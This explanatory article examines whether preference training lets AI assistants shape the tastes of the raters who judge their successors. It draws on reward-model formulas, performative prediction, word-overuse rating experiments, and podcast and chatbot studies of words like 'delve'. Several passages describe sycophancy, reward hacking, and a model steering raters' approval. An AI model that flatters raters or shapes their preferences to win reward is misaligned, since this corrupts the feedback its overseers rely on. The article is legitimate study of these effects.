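# How AI models trained on human approval may reshape the tastes of later raters

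## How approval training can change its own judges

Companies that build chat assistants such as ChatGPT train them partly on human judgments, a practice called approval training here. People read two or more answers to the same question and pick the one they like better, and the company adjusts the assistant to produce more answers like it. A rater is anyone whose judgments are used in this training, whether a contractor paid to compare answers or an ordinary user who clicks on the better of two replies. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a scoring model learns to predict the raters' choices, and its scores are used to train the assistant. Direct preference optimisation is a simpler method that trains the assistant on the raters' choices without a separate scoring model.

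Developers repeat the training with new judgments for each new model. The contractors who rated OpenAI's early assistants did so before ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022. Someone who rates answers in 2026 has probably already read a lot of assistant prose, some of it while rating. If that reading changes what people like, assistants help shape the standard by which people judge later assistants. It is not yet known whether this happens or how strongly, and the evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others.

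### From choices to scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI used a screening test to hire 40 contractors, who wrote sample answers, and trained its language model GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked alternative answers to each of about 33,000 requests. OpenAI used these rankings to train a reward model, which gives each answer a single score, higher for answers that raters would tend to choose. In the last step, the assistant answered about 31,000 requests, and the reward model scored the answers instead of human raters. The training algorithm used these scores to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

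Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns two scores into the chance that one answer beats the other. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, gives it in this form, for answers A and B with rewards r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. The gap is 1, so the probability that a rater picks A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, and raters should pick A in about 73 of 100 comparisons. To fit the rewards, the developer starts with the raters' choices and looks for the rewards that make them most probable. If A wins 73 of 100 comparisons, the fitted gap is about 1.

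The formula depends only on the gap between the two rewards. If raters become harder to please in general, both rewards can fall by the same amount, leaving the probability unchanged. A change of taste affects the gap only when it favours one kind of answer over another. If next year's raters choose A 88 times in 100, the fitted gap rises to about 2 and the next assistant gets a stronger push towards A. This happens whether the raters have noticed a real merit in A or have simply read a lot of text like it.

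Raters preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model, which was trained on human approval, to those of GPT-3 about 85% of the time. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. Ouyang and colleagues note that the training fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers. Lambert adds that this stage of training is largely about style, so style is a natural place to look for any effect of one model on the raters who judge the next.

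Each round of collecting judgments, training on them and releasing the result produces one model generation. Ouyang and colleagues note that the ranking and training steps can be repeated indefinitely, with new comparisons collected on the current best model, though most of their own comparisons came from versions trained only to imitate sample answers. According to Lambert, developers now want judgments on answers from the current model family, because different models write differently and judgments of a closely related model train the new one more reliably. Professional raters therefore spend their working days reading answers from the model family they are helping to train. Many applications also ask everyday users to choose between two replies or click a thumbs-up. Some companies train on those clicks, and others use them only to compare models.

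### Four links

For one model's habits to come back as its successor's training signal, four things have to happen in a row.

Approval training can change its own judges only if raters' preferences enter the model, a step called the training link. The InstructGPT results support this link for preferences in general. Showing it for a particular habit, such as overusing certain words, takes more evidence, because the model may have picked up the habit from the web text it first trained on or from the sample answers it imitated. Good evidence would show that raters favour answers with the habit when the answers are otherwise alike, and that the habit is more common after approval training than before.

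In the spread link, the model's habits have to reach the public. This depends on exposure, meaning how much AI-written text a person has read or worked with before judging. Researchers can seldom observe exposure directly, so they look for its effects on human language. To do this, they need a feature distinctive of assistants, measurements from before and after a release, and comparison words that assistants do not overuse, to detect trends already under way. Even then, the evidence does not show that tastes have changed, since a speaker can pick up a word without liking it.

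Approval training can change its own judges only if exposure to AI text changes what people like. Taste drift is any change over time in the answers or styles that people prefer, whatever the cause, and model-made taste is the part caused by exposure to earlier models. Ideally, an experiment would isolate that part by randomly assigning people to read AI text heavily or lightly for months, then having them judge the same fixed answers without knowing who or what wrote them. The evidence for this taste link is mostly less direct. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, model the whole loop mathematically and observe that earlier work largely held users' preferences fixed. To justify letting preferences change, they cite findings that AI assistance alters the tone and vocabulary of people's writing, that biased writing assistants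 shift users' opinions, and that AI-assisted work by different people comes out more alike. These findings concern what people write and believe, which is close to taste, but a person who writes more like an assistant may still prefer to read something else.

Exposure could also have the opposite effect. Readers may tire of a style because they see it everywhere, and so approve of it less. The next round of training would then discourage that style, making the loop self-correcting.

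Finally, the changed taste has to enter the next model's training. The people whose taste has changed must be among the raters, and their judgments must affect the result. Written instructions to raters might limit this effect. Lambert lists as open questions whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values, and whether the repetitive work of labelling itself shifts their preferences. The direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one on judgments from heavily exposed raters and one on judgments from raters with little exposure, and compare them. Outsiders cannot easily run even a rough version of this test on the models people use. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developer collected them.

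One smaller part of the return link is easier to test: whether a change in raters affects a model fitted to their answers. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports that models fitted to individual participants' answers over repeated sessions made significantly more errors for participants whose responses were unstable. This supports the claim that a change in raters matters to a fitted model, but it doesn't show whether AI text caused the change, because unstable preferences of any origin could produce the same result.

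*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a similar loop for beliefs, in which models learn people's beliefs from data, reinforce them through what they generate, and learn the reinforced beliefs again in later training. Tastes shaped by models are harder to detect and harder to call mistaken than factual beliefs, because people can't check a preference for short paragraphs, for example, against facts about the world.

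### When a release changes its own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it aims to predict. In the paper's example, a bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. By extension, a model is performative if its release changes the data that developers will use to train or judge it or its successor.

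Ordinary machine learning assumes one fixed source of data. Perdomo and colleagues instead pair every possible model θ with the data D(θ) that would appear after its release. There are then two senses in which a model can be a good one:

- A stable point is a model that retraining leaves alone. Among all models, it has the lowest error on the data that its own release produced.
- The best achievable point, which they call performatively optimal, has the lowest error when each model faces the data that its own release would produce.

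Their illustration is a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In one version, with numbers chosen here for simplicity, the coin lands heads 70% of the time if nobody publishes a forecast. For each percentage point a published forecast is above 50%, the true chance of heads rises by 0.2 points. A forecaster who has seen the old data publishes 70%, and the chance rises to 74%. Retraining raises the forecast to 74% and the chance to 74.8%. With further retraining, the process settles at a stable point of 75%, where the forecast matches the true chance.

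The best achievable forecast is about 83%, even though the coin then lands heads only about 77% of the time. Its average squared error is slightly lower than at the stable point, 0.183 against 0.188, because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. In *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, a review of the work that grew out of the original paper, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish two ways to reach a low error: learning, which fits the data as they are, and steering, which changes the data so that they are easier to fit.

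For assistants, a stable point would be an assistant that developers get again when they retrain on approval it has helped to shape. Developers would see no reason in the ratings to change it, even if people would have liked a different assistant more once they got used to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason. The assistant with the highest achievable approval might earn some of that approval by steering the raters, and whether that counts as gaming is a separate question. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape its data while its predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. So even a reward model that predicts raters' choices very well may be predicting a taste that earlier models helped to create.

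The coin example also shows why the loop's strength matters more than its existence. If each point of forecast added a fiftieth of a point to the true chance instead of a fifth, retraining would settle at about 70.4%, and the effect would be too small to need a theory. For assistants, the corresponding number, which nobody appears to have measured, would combine the spread, taste and return links, so weakness in any one of them could make the whole effect negligible.

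The basic theory, from Perdomo and colleagues, assumes that a model produces the same data whenever it is released, which doesn't quite fit taste. Readers have memories, and a style that seemed fresh in 2022 may draw a different response from people who have since read it daily. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), describes a "stateful" version in which the new data depend on both the released model and the earlier data. That version is a more natural starting point for taste. Kehrenberg and colleagues also know of no work that has built a dataset by deploying a series of real models and recording how the data changed, so experiments in the field rely on synthetic data or on real data with an artificial response added.

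### Three things the loop resembles

Approval can be misplaced within a single session, even if the rater's taste hasn't changed. A rater may choose an answer because it flatters them or because its confident tone hides an error. Lambert lists flattery and excessive agreement among the known biases of preference data.

Raters may also let an AI system do the judging. Developers do this openly when they use AI feedback in place of human choices, and a contractor might do it without telling anyone. An existing model then influences its successor directly, even if human tastes stay the same.

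Repeatedly training a model on its own output can make that output less varied, a problem known as model collapse, although Lambert judges that mixing in human data and filtering well largely prevent it. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) studies several models that train on one another's output after people have selected the samples they prefer. Such a system can drift a long way even when those people's preferences stay the same.

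### Where the evidence falls

No published study appears to follow the whole loop, in which one model changes people's tastes and those tastes then shape the training of the next model. Each available case bears on part of it. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) covers the training step, with an experiment on the words that feedback raters prefer.

| Case | Link on which it bears |
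|---|---|
| Rating experiment by Juzek and Ward | Training |
| ChatGPT's vocabulary in unscripted speech | Spread |
| Studies of writers' and readers' preferences and of growing likeness in prose | Spread and taste |
| Writers who avoid the style of AI text | Taste, in the direction of dislike |
| Users who asked for the model GPT-4o back | Taste, as attachment to a familiar model |
| Votes on unchanged models at Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing assistants | Taste drift of any cause; also return, where developers train on such votes |
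| Simulation by Wei and colleagues | All four, by assumption |
| Statistical test for separating model-made taste from ordinary change | Taste |

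## An experiment on the words that feedback raters prefer

Juzek and Ward (2025) examined whether training contributes to models' overuse of words such as "delve", "intricate" and "nuanced". These words became far more common in scientific abstracts after ChatGPT came out and have since turned up in unscripted speech. The researchers first identified words that a model uses more after assistant training, then tested whether people prefer text that contains them.

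### Finding the words

Meta publishes its Llama models both before and after assistant training, which OpenAI does not do for ChatGPT. Juzek and Ward therefore used two versions of Llama 3.2-3B. The Base version was trained only to predict the next word, while the Instruct version was also trained on sample answers and human preferences. Each version continued 9,853 abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. All the abstracts dated from 2020, before assistants were in wide use.

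Juzek and Ward then compared how often each word occurred in the two sets of continuations. If Base uses a word twice per million words and Instruct uses it ten times, the word has risen by 400%. "Nuanced" rose by about 8,300%, so Instruct used it about 84 times as often as Base. A passage gets a higher word score when it contains more of the words that rose. For instance, the invented sentence "We give a nuanced account of the enzyme" would score higher than "We give a detailed account of the enzyme" if "detailed" rose less than "nuanced".

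The resulting list fits people's complaints about AI text. Of 32 words that earlier research had named as overused in AI text, 28 were more common in Instruct than in Base. The list also has some noise. For example, "radar" rose by 2,590% because several abstracts were about radar, and Instruct stayed on that topic while Base did not.

In *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026) extended the comparison to six model families and 42,000 abstracts, and added the second half of each original abstract as a human reference. If a word appears in 10% of human passages, 12% of Base passages and 20% of Instruct passages, Instruct exceeds Base by 8 points, but Base already exceeds the human rate by 2, so they attribute 6 points to later training. "Furthermore", "additionally", "highlight" and "crucial" all scored high on this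 measure. In five of the six families, Instruct was closer to human usage overall than Base was. When they counted only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, that advantage shrank in every family and reversed in four.

This does not show that human raters caused the change, because Instruct models have also been trained to imitate sample answers. Ming, Hernandez and Juzek (2026), in *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias*, accept that their Base–Instruct comparison cannot separate the two kinds of training. The OLMo-2 models can be used to separate them roughly, because their developer released versions from between the stages. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how much each stage narrowed the range of ways a model might continue a story. In the smaller model, imitating sample answers caused a 42.3% drop and preference training a 20.5% drop. In the larger one, the figures were 14.9% and 25.6%.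 Either stage can therefore have the larger effect, although these figures measure variety in general and not the use of "delve". There is some evidence that preference training affects wording in particular. In two other open model series, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found that it made the vocabulary of different models more similar.

### Asking people to choose

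To find out whether raters like these words, Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They chose participants mostly from Africa because companies often hire feedback workers in poorer countries. Participants saw two versions of an abstract, matched for length, one with a high word score and one with a low score, and picked the one they preferred. There were 30 pairs.

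Juzek and Ward excluded 46.8% of the ratings they collected. Of the 4,039 they kept, 52.4% favoured the word-heavy version. Careless clicking pulls a result towards 50%, so removing it should reveal a real preference more clearly rather than create a false one. However, the people who remain may not resemble working raters. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, had suggested that hurried, underpaid raters treat certain words as a quick sign of quality. If so, strict screening would discard the ratings that show the strongest preference.

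The statistical evidence for a preference is weaker than it looks. The word-heavy version won 52.4% of ratings, and a simple test against an even split gave a probability below 1% of so large a difference arising by chance. But that test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each participant supplied several. Juzek and Ward also fitted a mixed-effects model, which allows for differences between participants and between pairs of abstracts. It gave the same estimate with a z-score of 33.2, but that score compares the estimate with zero, which would mean nobody ever chose the word-heavy version, when the relevant comparison is with 50%. The reported numbers imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only about 1.5 standard errors above an even split, below the usual threshold of about 2. A small average preference remains the best estimate, but the data are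 also compatible with no preference.

The 2024 paper included a similar experiment with 201 participants in India. In 607 ratings of the relevant pairs, Juzek and Ward found no overall preference for the overused words. When the word-heavy abstract had "delve" in its first sentence, participants chose the other version about 58% of the time. The null result is not strong evidence against a preference, because the experimenters had told ChatGPT to work particular words into the abstracts, and forcing in a word like "surpasses" where it doesn't fit makes a text worse.

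The 2025 data contain a similar exception. Participants chose the word-heavy version only 46.6% of the time when it included "nuanced", against 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this after the fact and say that it needs more data. They suspect that the word stood out to participants and put them off, as "delve" seems to have done, but the pairs also differed in other words, any of which could have had that effect. If the pattern is real, rater preference becomes a less straightforward explanation for the very large rise of "nuanced" in Llama's output, since participants seem to have mildly disliked the word. Llama's own raters may have felt differently about it, or Llama may have picked it up from the sample answers.

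### How training magnifies a slight preference

A preference of 52.4% seems far too small to explain a word becoming many times more common. But approval training does not aim to reproduce the raters' percentages. It aims for high reward, and under the Bradley–Terry formula a 52.4% preference corresponds to a reward gap of

ln(0.524 / 0.476) ≈ 0.096

With nothing to hold it back, a perfectly trained model would always give the answer with the highest reward, however small the gap, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains. Developers restrain it with a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. The penalty ties the new model to a reference model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this is usually the version that has learned from sample answers but not yet from preferences. Training then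 looks for the model with the highest value of

average reward − λ × (divergence from the reference model)

The weight λ (lambda) sets how much reward the model must gain to justify moving away from the reference. Making an answer more likely costs more the further its probability has already risen above the reference level. For two possible answers A and B, the best balance comes at the point where shifting a little more probability from B to A would cost as much in penalty as it gained in reward. At that point,

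odds of A over B after training = odds in the reference model × exp(reward gap / λ)

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves an equivalent result and reports that developers typically choose a λ between 0.01 and 0.1. The table applies the formula to the 52.4% preference, assuming the reference model gives the two versions equally often.

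| λ | Multiplier on the odds | Share of word-heavy answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 72% |
| 0.05 | 6.8 | 87% |
| 0.01 | about 15,000 | over 99.9% |

The result also depends on the reference model. If it gave the word-heavy version only once in 100 answers, a λ of 0.05 would raise that to between six and seven. With stronger preferences, the minority's answer almost disappears. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, 80% of raters prefer one answer, and with λ at 0.1 the trained model gives it 99.9999% of the time. They apply the same reasoning to synonyms, where the model can end up nearly always using one of two words even though raters may hardly care which. For a preference as slight as 52.4%, that happens only towards the lower end of the usual range of λ.

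The calculation is an illustration, not an estimate of what happened to Llama. The abstracts differed in many words at once, so the 52.4% preference cannot be attributed to "intricate" or any other single word. The formula also magnifies the uncertainty in that figure along with the preference. A standard error of 1.6 points, taken at face value, gives a plausible range of about 49% to 55% for the preference. With λ at 0.05, the multiplier could then be anything from about 0.6, which would make the words rarer, to about 80.

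Real assistants also choose among a huge number of possible answers, which can reverse the effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows how a few answers with very high rewards can outweigh an average preference. Suppose every word-heavy answer has a reward of 1, while 99% of plain answers have a reward of 0 and the remaining 1% have a reward of 3. With a weak push towards reward (λ = 1), training favours the word-heavy group by 2.7 to 1.2. With a stronger push (λ = 0.25), the rare high-reward plain answers count for much more, and training favours the plain group by about 1,600 to 55. So a reward model that scores fancy words higher on average need not produce an assistant that overuses them.

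If a developer uses the newly trained model as the next reference and trains again with the same rewards, the multipliers compound. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, in theory, k such rounds have the same result as one round with λ divided by k. Three rounds at λ = 0.05 would multiply the odds by about 320, compared with 6.8 for one round. The multipliers would not compound if the developer started each model generation from a fresh base model. Where they do compound, a verbal habit can grow from one generation to the next while the raters' taste stays the same, so a growing habit is not in itself evidence of taste drift.

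By the same arithmetic, the next model's vocabulary could change noticeably even if reading AI text moved raters only from indifference to a 52.4% preference. Few people would notice such a small change in themselves, and an experiment would need about 3,400 independent ratings to have a good chance of detecting it.

### Whose taste enters the model

Juzek and Ward recruited their participants well after ChatGPT's release. If people already liked words such as "intricate" before 2022, the experiment shows a human taste that approval training could have passed on to models. But participants may instead have learned to like these words, or to associate them with good writing, by reading what assistants write. In that case, the 52.4% figure is partly a result of the model vocabulary it is supposed to explain. The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities because it compares two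 kinds of text, not people with more and less exposure to assistants' writing.

Some evidence supports an older origin. Juzek and Ward identified 21 word forms that had spiked in abstracts and that ChatGPT overused, and almost all of them were already becoming more common before ChatGPT came out. Because that trend is in use rather than preference, old ratings would be better evidence. HH-RLHF, the public set of human preferences on which Slocum and colleagues trained their models, predates ChatGPT. If its raters favoured the same words in answers that were otherwise similar, they cannot have got that taste from ChatGPT, though they were reading an earlier assistant's answers as they rated.

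One explanation Juzek and Ward offer for their result is a mismatch between raters and users. Feedback workers tend to live in the Global South, while most criticism of "delve" and similar words has come from the Global North. The training may have given the model its raters' preferences, as intended, and the words may still annoy many users. Juzek and colleagues therefore ask whether "misalignment" is the right name for the problem. The 2025 experiment cannot confirm the mismatch because it had no comparison group of users in the Global North.

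Juzek and Ward checked the International Corpus of English, a collection of texts from different varieties of the language, and found no variety in which the overused words were especially common. This is evidence against the popular idea that "delve" comes from the English of the raters' own countries, such as Nigeria. But the check is weak for rare words, because most varieties are represented by about a million words of text, and "delve" occurred only 0.58 times per million words even in PubMed abstracts from 2020.

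The other reading is that models are speeding up an ordinary change in language between generations. Feedback workers tend to be young, and the words were already becoming more common. Approval training could have picked up younger speakers' preferences and spread them to everyone at once. Some of the drift in taste would then have happened without assistants, and models would have caused only the extra speed.

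Juzek and Ward also leave open whether the task itself causes the preference. A rater skimming an unfamiliar abstract may take a scholarly-sounding word as a sign that the content is good. This explanation fits Ming and colleagues' finding that, in most of the six model families, the Instruct version used a larger share of words with French or Latin roots. English speakers have long associated such words with formality and status, and Ming and colleagues tentatively describe the change as a shift towards a "language of prestige". A rater who uses these words as a shortcut doesn't necessarily enjoy reading them, and might choose differently with more time.

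Some of the taste a model learns may come from another model instead of human raters. The preference data for Olmo 3, a later model in the OLMo series, include pairs judged by a GPT model, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026).

Most of this evidence comes from scientific English, and the rating experiments used only English. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) has since compiled lists of overused words for many more languages, but these lists do not show which words raters in those languages prefer.

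Juzek and Ward suggest that developers who want to reduce the overuse could recruit a more varied group of raters or rebalance the preference data. Public awareness may also help reduce it. In their 2024 paper, they expected that people who had learned to recognise AI words might influence later feedback, and some of the best-known words have since become less common in papers. Training would also magnify a dislike of these words. If the 46.6% figure for pairs with "nuanced" were a stable preference, the same formula with λ at 0.05 would cut the odds of the word-heavy version to about a fifteenth.

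## ChatGPT's vocabulary in unscripted speech

Words that models favour, such as "delve", can affect later raters only if they reach people. Written text is poor evidence that people have adopted them. Someone who published a 2024 abstract containing "delve" may have picked up the word, or may have pasted in a paragraph that ChatGPT wrote. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) call this problem human-authorship indeterminacy in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*. It also affects prepared talks, because a speaker may be reading an AI-written script. People in unscripted conversation mostly have to find their own words, so a new word there is better evidence of adoption.

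Anderson and colleagues collected 22.1 million words from 17 podcasts, mostly about science and technology, with equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022. Twenty words associated with AI became moderately more common as a group, while 87 of their synonyms showed no significant overall change. Within the group, "surpass" more than doubled in frequency, but "realm" and "crucial" became significantly rarer. "Delve" rose by 47%, which was not statistically significant because the word occurred only about 30 times in the older episodes and 50 in the newer ones.

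The cause of the change is uncertain. Many of these words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, and use of "align" may have risen because people were talking more about aligning AI with human values. Attributing the change to ChatGPT would require knowing how people would have spoken without it.

Hiromu Yakura and his colleagues tried to estimate this in a much larger study. Yakura, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, told Scientific American that he noticed himself using "delve" more about a year after ChatGPT came out and wondered whether other people were too. In 2026, the team reported an analysis of 824,634 podcast episodes, totaling 737,083 hours, and an experiment on how people pick up a chatbot's words.

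### Finding spontaneous speech and ChatGPT's favourite words

The episodes were in English and came out between January 2017 and April 2026. Yakura's team kept an episode only if a ten-minute slice from its middle had at least two speakers and four changes of speaker. Because conversations can still be scripted, three people also listened to clips from 399 episodes and rated how spontaneous they sounded, based on hesitations, repetitions and slips of the tongue. The team trained a classifier to predict these ratings from the audio and used it to screen the remaining episodes. The classifier was right about 90% of the time at the chosen cut-off, so some scripted speech probably remains.

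The team transcribed every episode with the same software. This matters because changes in transcription can look like changes in speech. In YouTube's own transcripts, for example, "um" suddenly became more common around May 2020, probably because YouTube had switched to software that wrote it down.

To find the words that ChatGPT favours, the researchers took scientific abstracts written by people and asked three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo, to polish, improve or clarify them. They then compared how many abstracts contained each word before and after editing. A word's GPT score is

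GPT score = ln(odds that an edited abstract contains the word / odds that an original does)

Suppose a word appears in 10 of 1,000 original abstracts and in 100 of the 1,000 edited ones. Its odds rise from 10/990 to 100/900, or about elevenfold, which gives a score of 2.4. A word scores zero if editing doesn't change how common it is. "Delve" had the highest score, above 4, so editing multiplied its odds by more than 50. Nobody knows exactly which models and instructions people used, so the researchers calculated each score under 1,000 random mixtures of models, instructions and sources of abstracts, and took the median.

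Some words ChatGPT favours have other meanings that could distort the counts. A search for "swift" also finds Taylor Swift, a programming language, a banking network and a NASA telescope. The team used a language model to remove such cases from the podcast counts.

### Building a comparison for "delve"

The team estimated how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT by using a synthetic control. Economists developed this method for events that affect a single place, when no other place is similar enough for comparison. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2007), in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, applied it to a tobacco control programme that California introduced in 1988. They took a weighted average of other states that matched California before the programme, and used that average's later figures to estimate what California's cigarette sales would have been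 without it. They concluded that by 2000 the programme had lowered annual sales by about 26 packs per person.

In the podcast study, "delve" takes the place of California, and other words take the place of the other states. These donor words need a history of use similar to that of "delve", and ChatGPT's release should not have affected them. The researchers therefore excluded the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve", since people might use "delve" instead of one of them, and words that ChatGPT strongly over- or underuses. From the remaining words, they chose the 100 whose use had most closely followed that of "delve" over the six years before the release.

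A computer then searched for the weights that best reproduced the earlier history of "delve". The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. For science and technology podcasts, the result was

control = 0.236 × arc + 0.198 × dose + 0.161 × convey + 0.121 × trauma + 0.107 × Mars + smaller terms

Each word is measured by the logarithm of the share of episodes that contain it. The donor words have no obvious connection with "delve", but the method uses only their histories. If "delve" was already becoming more common before ChatGPT, a well-fitting control rises with it, and only a departure from that path counts as an effect. The older trends that made Anderson and colleagues cautious are therefore less of a problem here.

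The method's weakest assumption is that ChatGPT did not change how often people say the donor words. If it made them more common too, the gap between "delve" and its control understates the effect, and if it made them rarer, the gap overstates it. Yakura's team acknowledges that it cannot rule out either possibility.

### The rise

In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than its control (95% interval 22% to 63%) between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, roughly December 2023 to May 2024. The table gives the gap for each type of podcast in that period and in the last six months of the data, with 95% intervals in brackets.

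| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after release | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (22 to 63) | −15% (−35 to 8) |
| Education | +32% (−5 to 75) | −11% (−40 to 31) |
| Business | +31% (0 to 67) | −30% (−50 to 3) |
| Broad sample, not chosen by category | +9% (−15 to 32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |
| Sports | −7% (−40 to 41) | −38% (−68 to 13) |

The early gaps are in the order one would expect if exposure to AI text caused them, since people who talk about science and technology probably read more of it than people who talk about sport. But the intervals are wide and overlap, so the ordering is only suggestive, and there is no clear evidence of a rise in the broad sample or in sports. The study also did not measure how much AI text the speakers had read.

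Because "delve" is an extreme case and was already famous as a ChatGPT word, the researchers also looked at the whole vocabulary of the science and technology podcasts. Of the 3,535 words common enough to analyse, 36 were in the top 1% by GPT score. After ChatGPT's release, the use of 28 of these grew faster relative to their controls than before, and for 13 the evidence was strong enough to exclude a change of zero. The words that rose include "showcase", "boast" and "meticulous".

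The average change was modest, at about 7% extra growth per year, or around 11% over the 18 months that the team analysed. This was still more than twice the upper limit they found when they randomly shuffled the GPT scores among the words, and leaving out "delve" made little difference. Words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer in speech, so people seem to have picked up some of its favourites without copying its vocabulary as a whole.

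### Placebo tests

A gap could also open by chance, or because the control stops fitting after a while. To check this, Yakura's team repeated the analysis on each of the 100 donor words, which ChatGPT should not have affected. They built a control for each word from the other donors and measured how much worse it fitted after ChatGPT's release than before. The fit worsened more for "delve" than for any of the 100. If "delve" were just another unaffected word, it would rank first of the 101 by chance about 1% of the time.

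In another test, the researchers pretended that ChatGPT had come out in an earlier month and measured how much use of the top 36 words rose over the following 18 months. They tried all 28 dates for which that period ended before the real release, and none showed an average rise as large as the one after the real date. If the release had no effect, the real date would have about a 3% chance (1 in 29) of ranking first. This makes it less likely that ChatGPT just happened to favour words that were already becoming more common.

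The result for "delve" also held up when the team used different donor words or weights, though the evidence was weaker in some versions. Removing the ten podcasts that used the word most barely changed the increase. The same analysis of 360,445 academic talks on YouTube found a similar increase, although many of those speakers were probably working from prepared text.

These findings are good evidence for the spread link, at least among people who talk about science and technology in public. The placebo tests cannot exclude some other event in late 2022 that favoured the same words, but it is hard to think of one. It is less clear how the words reached the speakers. They may have used ChatGPT themselves, read papers and emails that it had edited, or heard the words from other people. Some hosts may also have asked ChatGPT for interview questions and used its wording on air, which the filters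 could miss.

### The fall

The rise of "delve" did not last. In the last six months of the data, the word was less frequent than its control in all five groups of podcasts, but the interval excluded zero only in the broad sample. The evidence that the earlier rise disappeared is therefore stronger than the evidence that "delve" is now rarer than it would have been without ChatGPT. Some other words ChatGPT favours also fell back, but not all did.

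One likely reason is that ChatGPT itself began to use "delve" less. When GPT-3.5-turbo edited abstracts, it multiplied the odds of the word by about 380, compared with 100 for GPT-4-turbo and 40 for GPT-4o. GPT-5, released in August 2025, left the word slightly less common than in the human originals. It also no longer overuses most of the other signature words.

Speakers may also have started avoiding "delve" once they knew it as an AI word. Yakura's team reports that its use dropped sharply after social media and the press began to discuss it. Avoidance would explain a fall below the control better than the change in the models does, because if people were only hearing the word less from ChatGPT, its use should return to normal and not fall further. Many writers seem to have avoided the word in their prose too.

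"Delve" is a counterexample to a simple version of the loop, in which each model generation strengthens the habits of the last. The word spread from ChatGPT to the public, but a later model used it less. The podcast data cannot show whether raters' growing dislike of the word caused the decline or whether OpenAI corrected it directly.

### An experiment with synonyms

The podcasts show what people said but not what they preferred. In April 2026, Yakura's team ran a preregistered experiment that comes closer to testing whether AI affects people's tastes. The team recruited 500 people through Prolific and excluded four who reported a colour vision deficiency, leaving 496.

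Each participant played 12 rounds of a picture game with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. In each round, the participant saw six cartoon scenes, and the chatbot was given only one of them. The participant asked the chatbot questions to work out which scene it had. After guessing and learning the right answer, the participant recorded a spoken description of that scene.

The researchers had secretly told the chatbot which words to use from 18 pairs of everyday synonyms, such as "cup" and "mug", "couch" and "sofa", and "to fix" and "to repair". For each participant, they used nine of the pairs and randomly assigned the chatbot one word from each. The chatbot used its assigned word even if the participant used the other one. Each assigned word came up in four of the 12 rounds.

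Random assignment solves the problem of self-selection, which the podcast study could only reduce. Some people already prefer "mug", and in ordinary life they might also choose to read things that say "mug". In the experiment, they were as likely to get a chatbot that said "cup" as one that said "mug". A consistent tendency to use the chatbot's word must therefore come from the game.

Participants next spent three minutes on number and spatial puzzles to take their minds off the conversation. They then saw new pictures and described three of them aloud for an imaginary future player, with no chatbot present. In these descriptions, they used the chatbot's word 58% of the time, its synonym 23% of the time, and sometimes neither.

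The effect is large for such a short exposure, but part of it may come from the game. Players who need to understand each other tend to settle on shared names, and participants may have kept those names because they were describing pictures for the same game. They had also been speaking throughout, so some were probably repeating their own earlier descriptions as well as the chatbot's.

The last task measured preference more directly. Participants saw nine pictures, one for each pair of synonyms they had met, and chose the word they would prefer to use. They picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time. Without any influence from the game, they would have picked it about 50% of the time, even if some of them strongly preferred "mug" to "cup" or the reverse.

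The 13-point difference understates the chatbot's influence. People chose a word 63% of the time when the chatbot had used it, so on average they chose it only 37% of the time when the chatbot had used its synonym. Changing the chatbot's word therefore changed the choice in about a quarter of cases, after subtracting any in which people moved away from the chatbot's word.

Before the final task, the researchers asked the 496 participants whether they had noticed anything about the chatbot's language, and only 15 (3%) had spotted the pattern. This makes deliberate imitation an unlikely explanation for the spoken descriptions. The evidence is slightly weaker for the final choice, because the question itself may have made some participants think back to the chatbot's wording.

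### From choosing a word to approving of an answer

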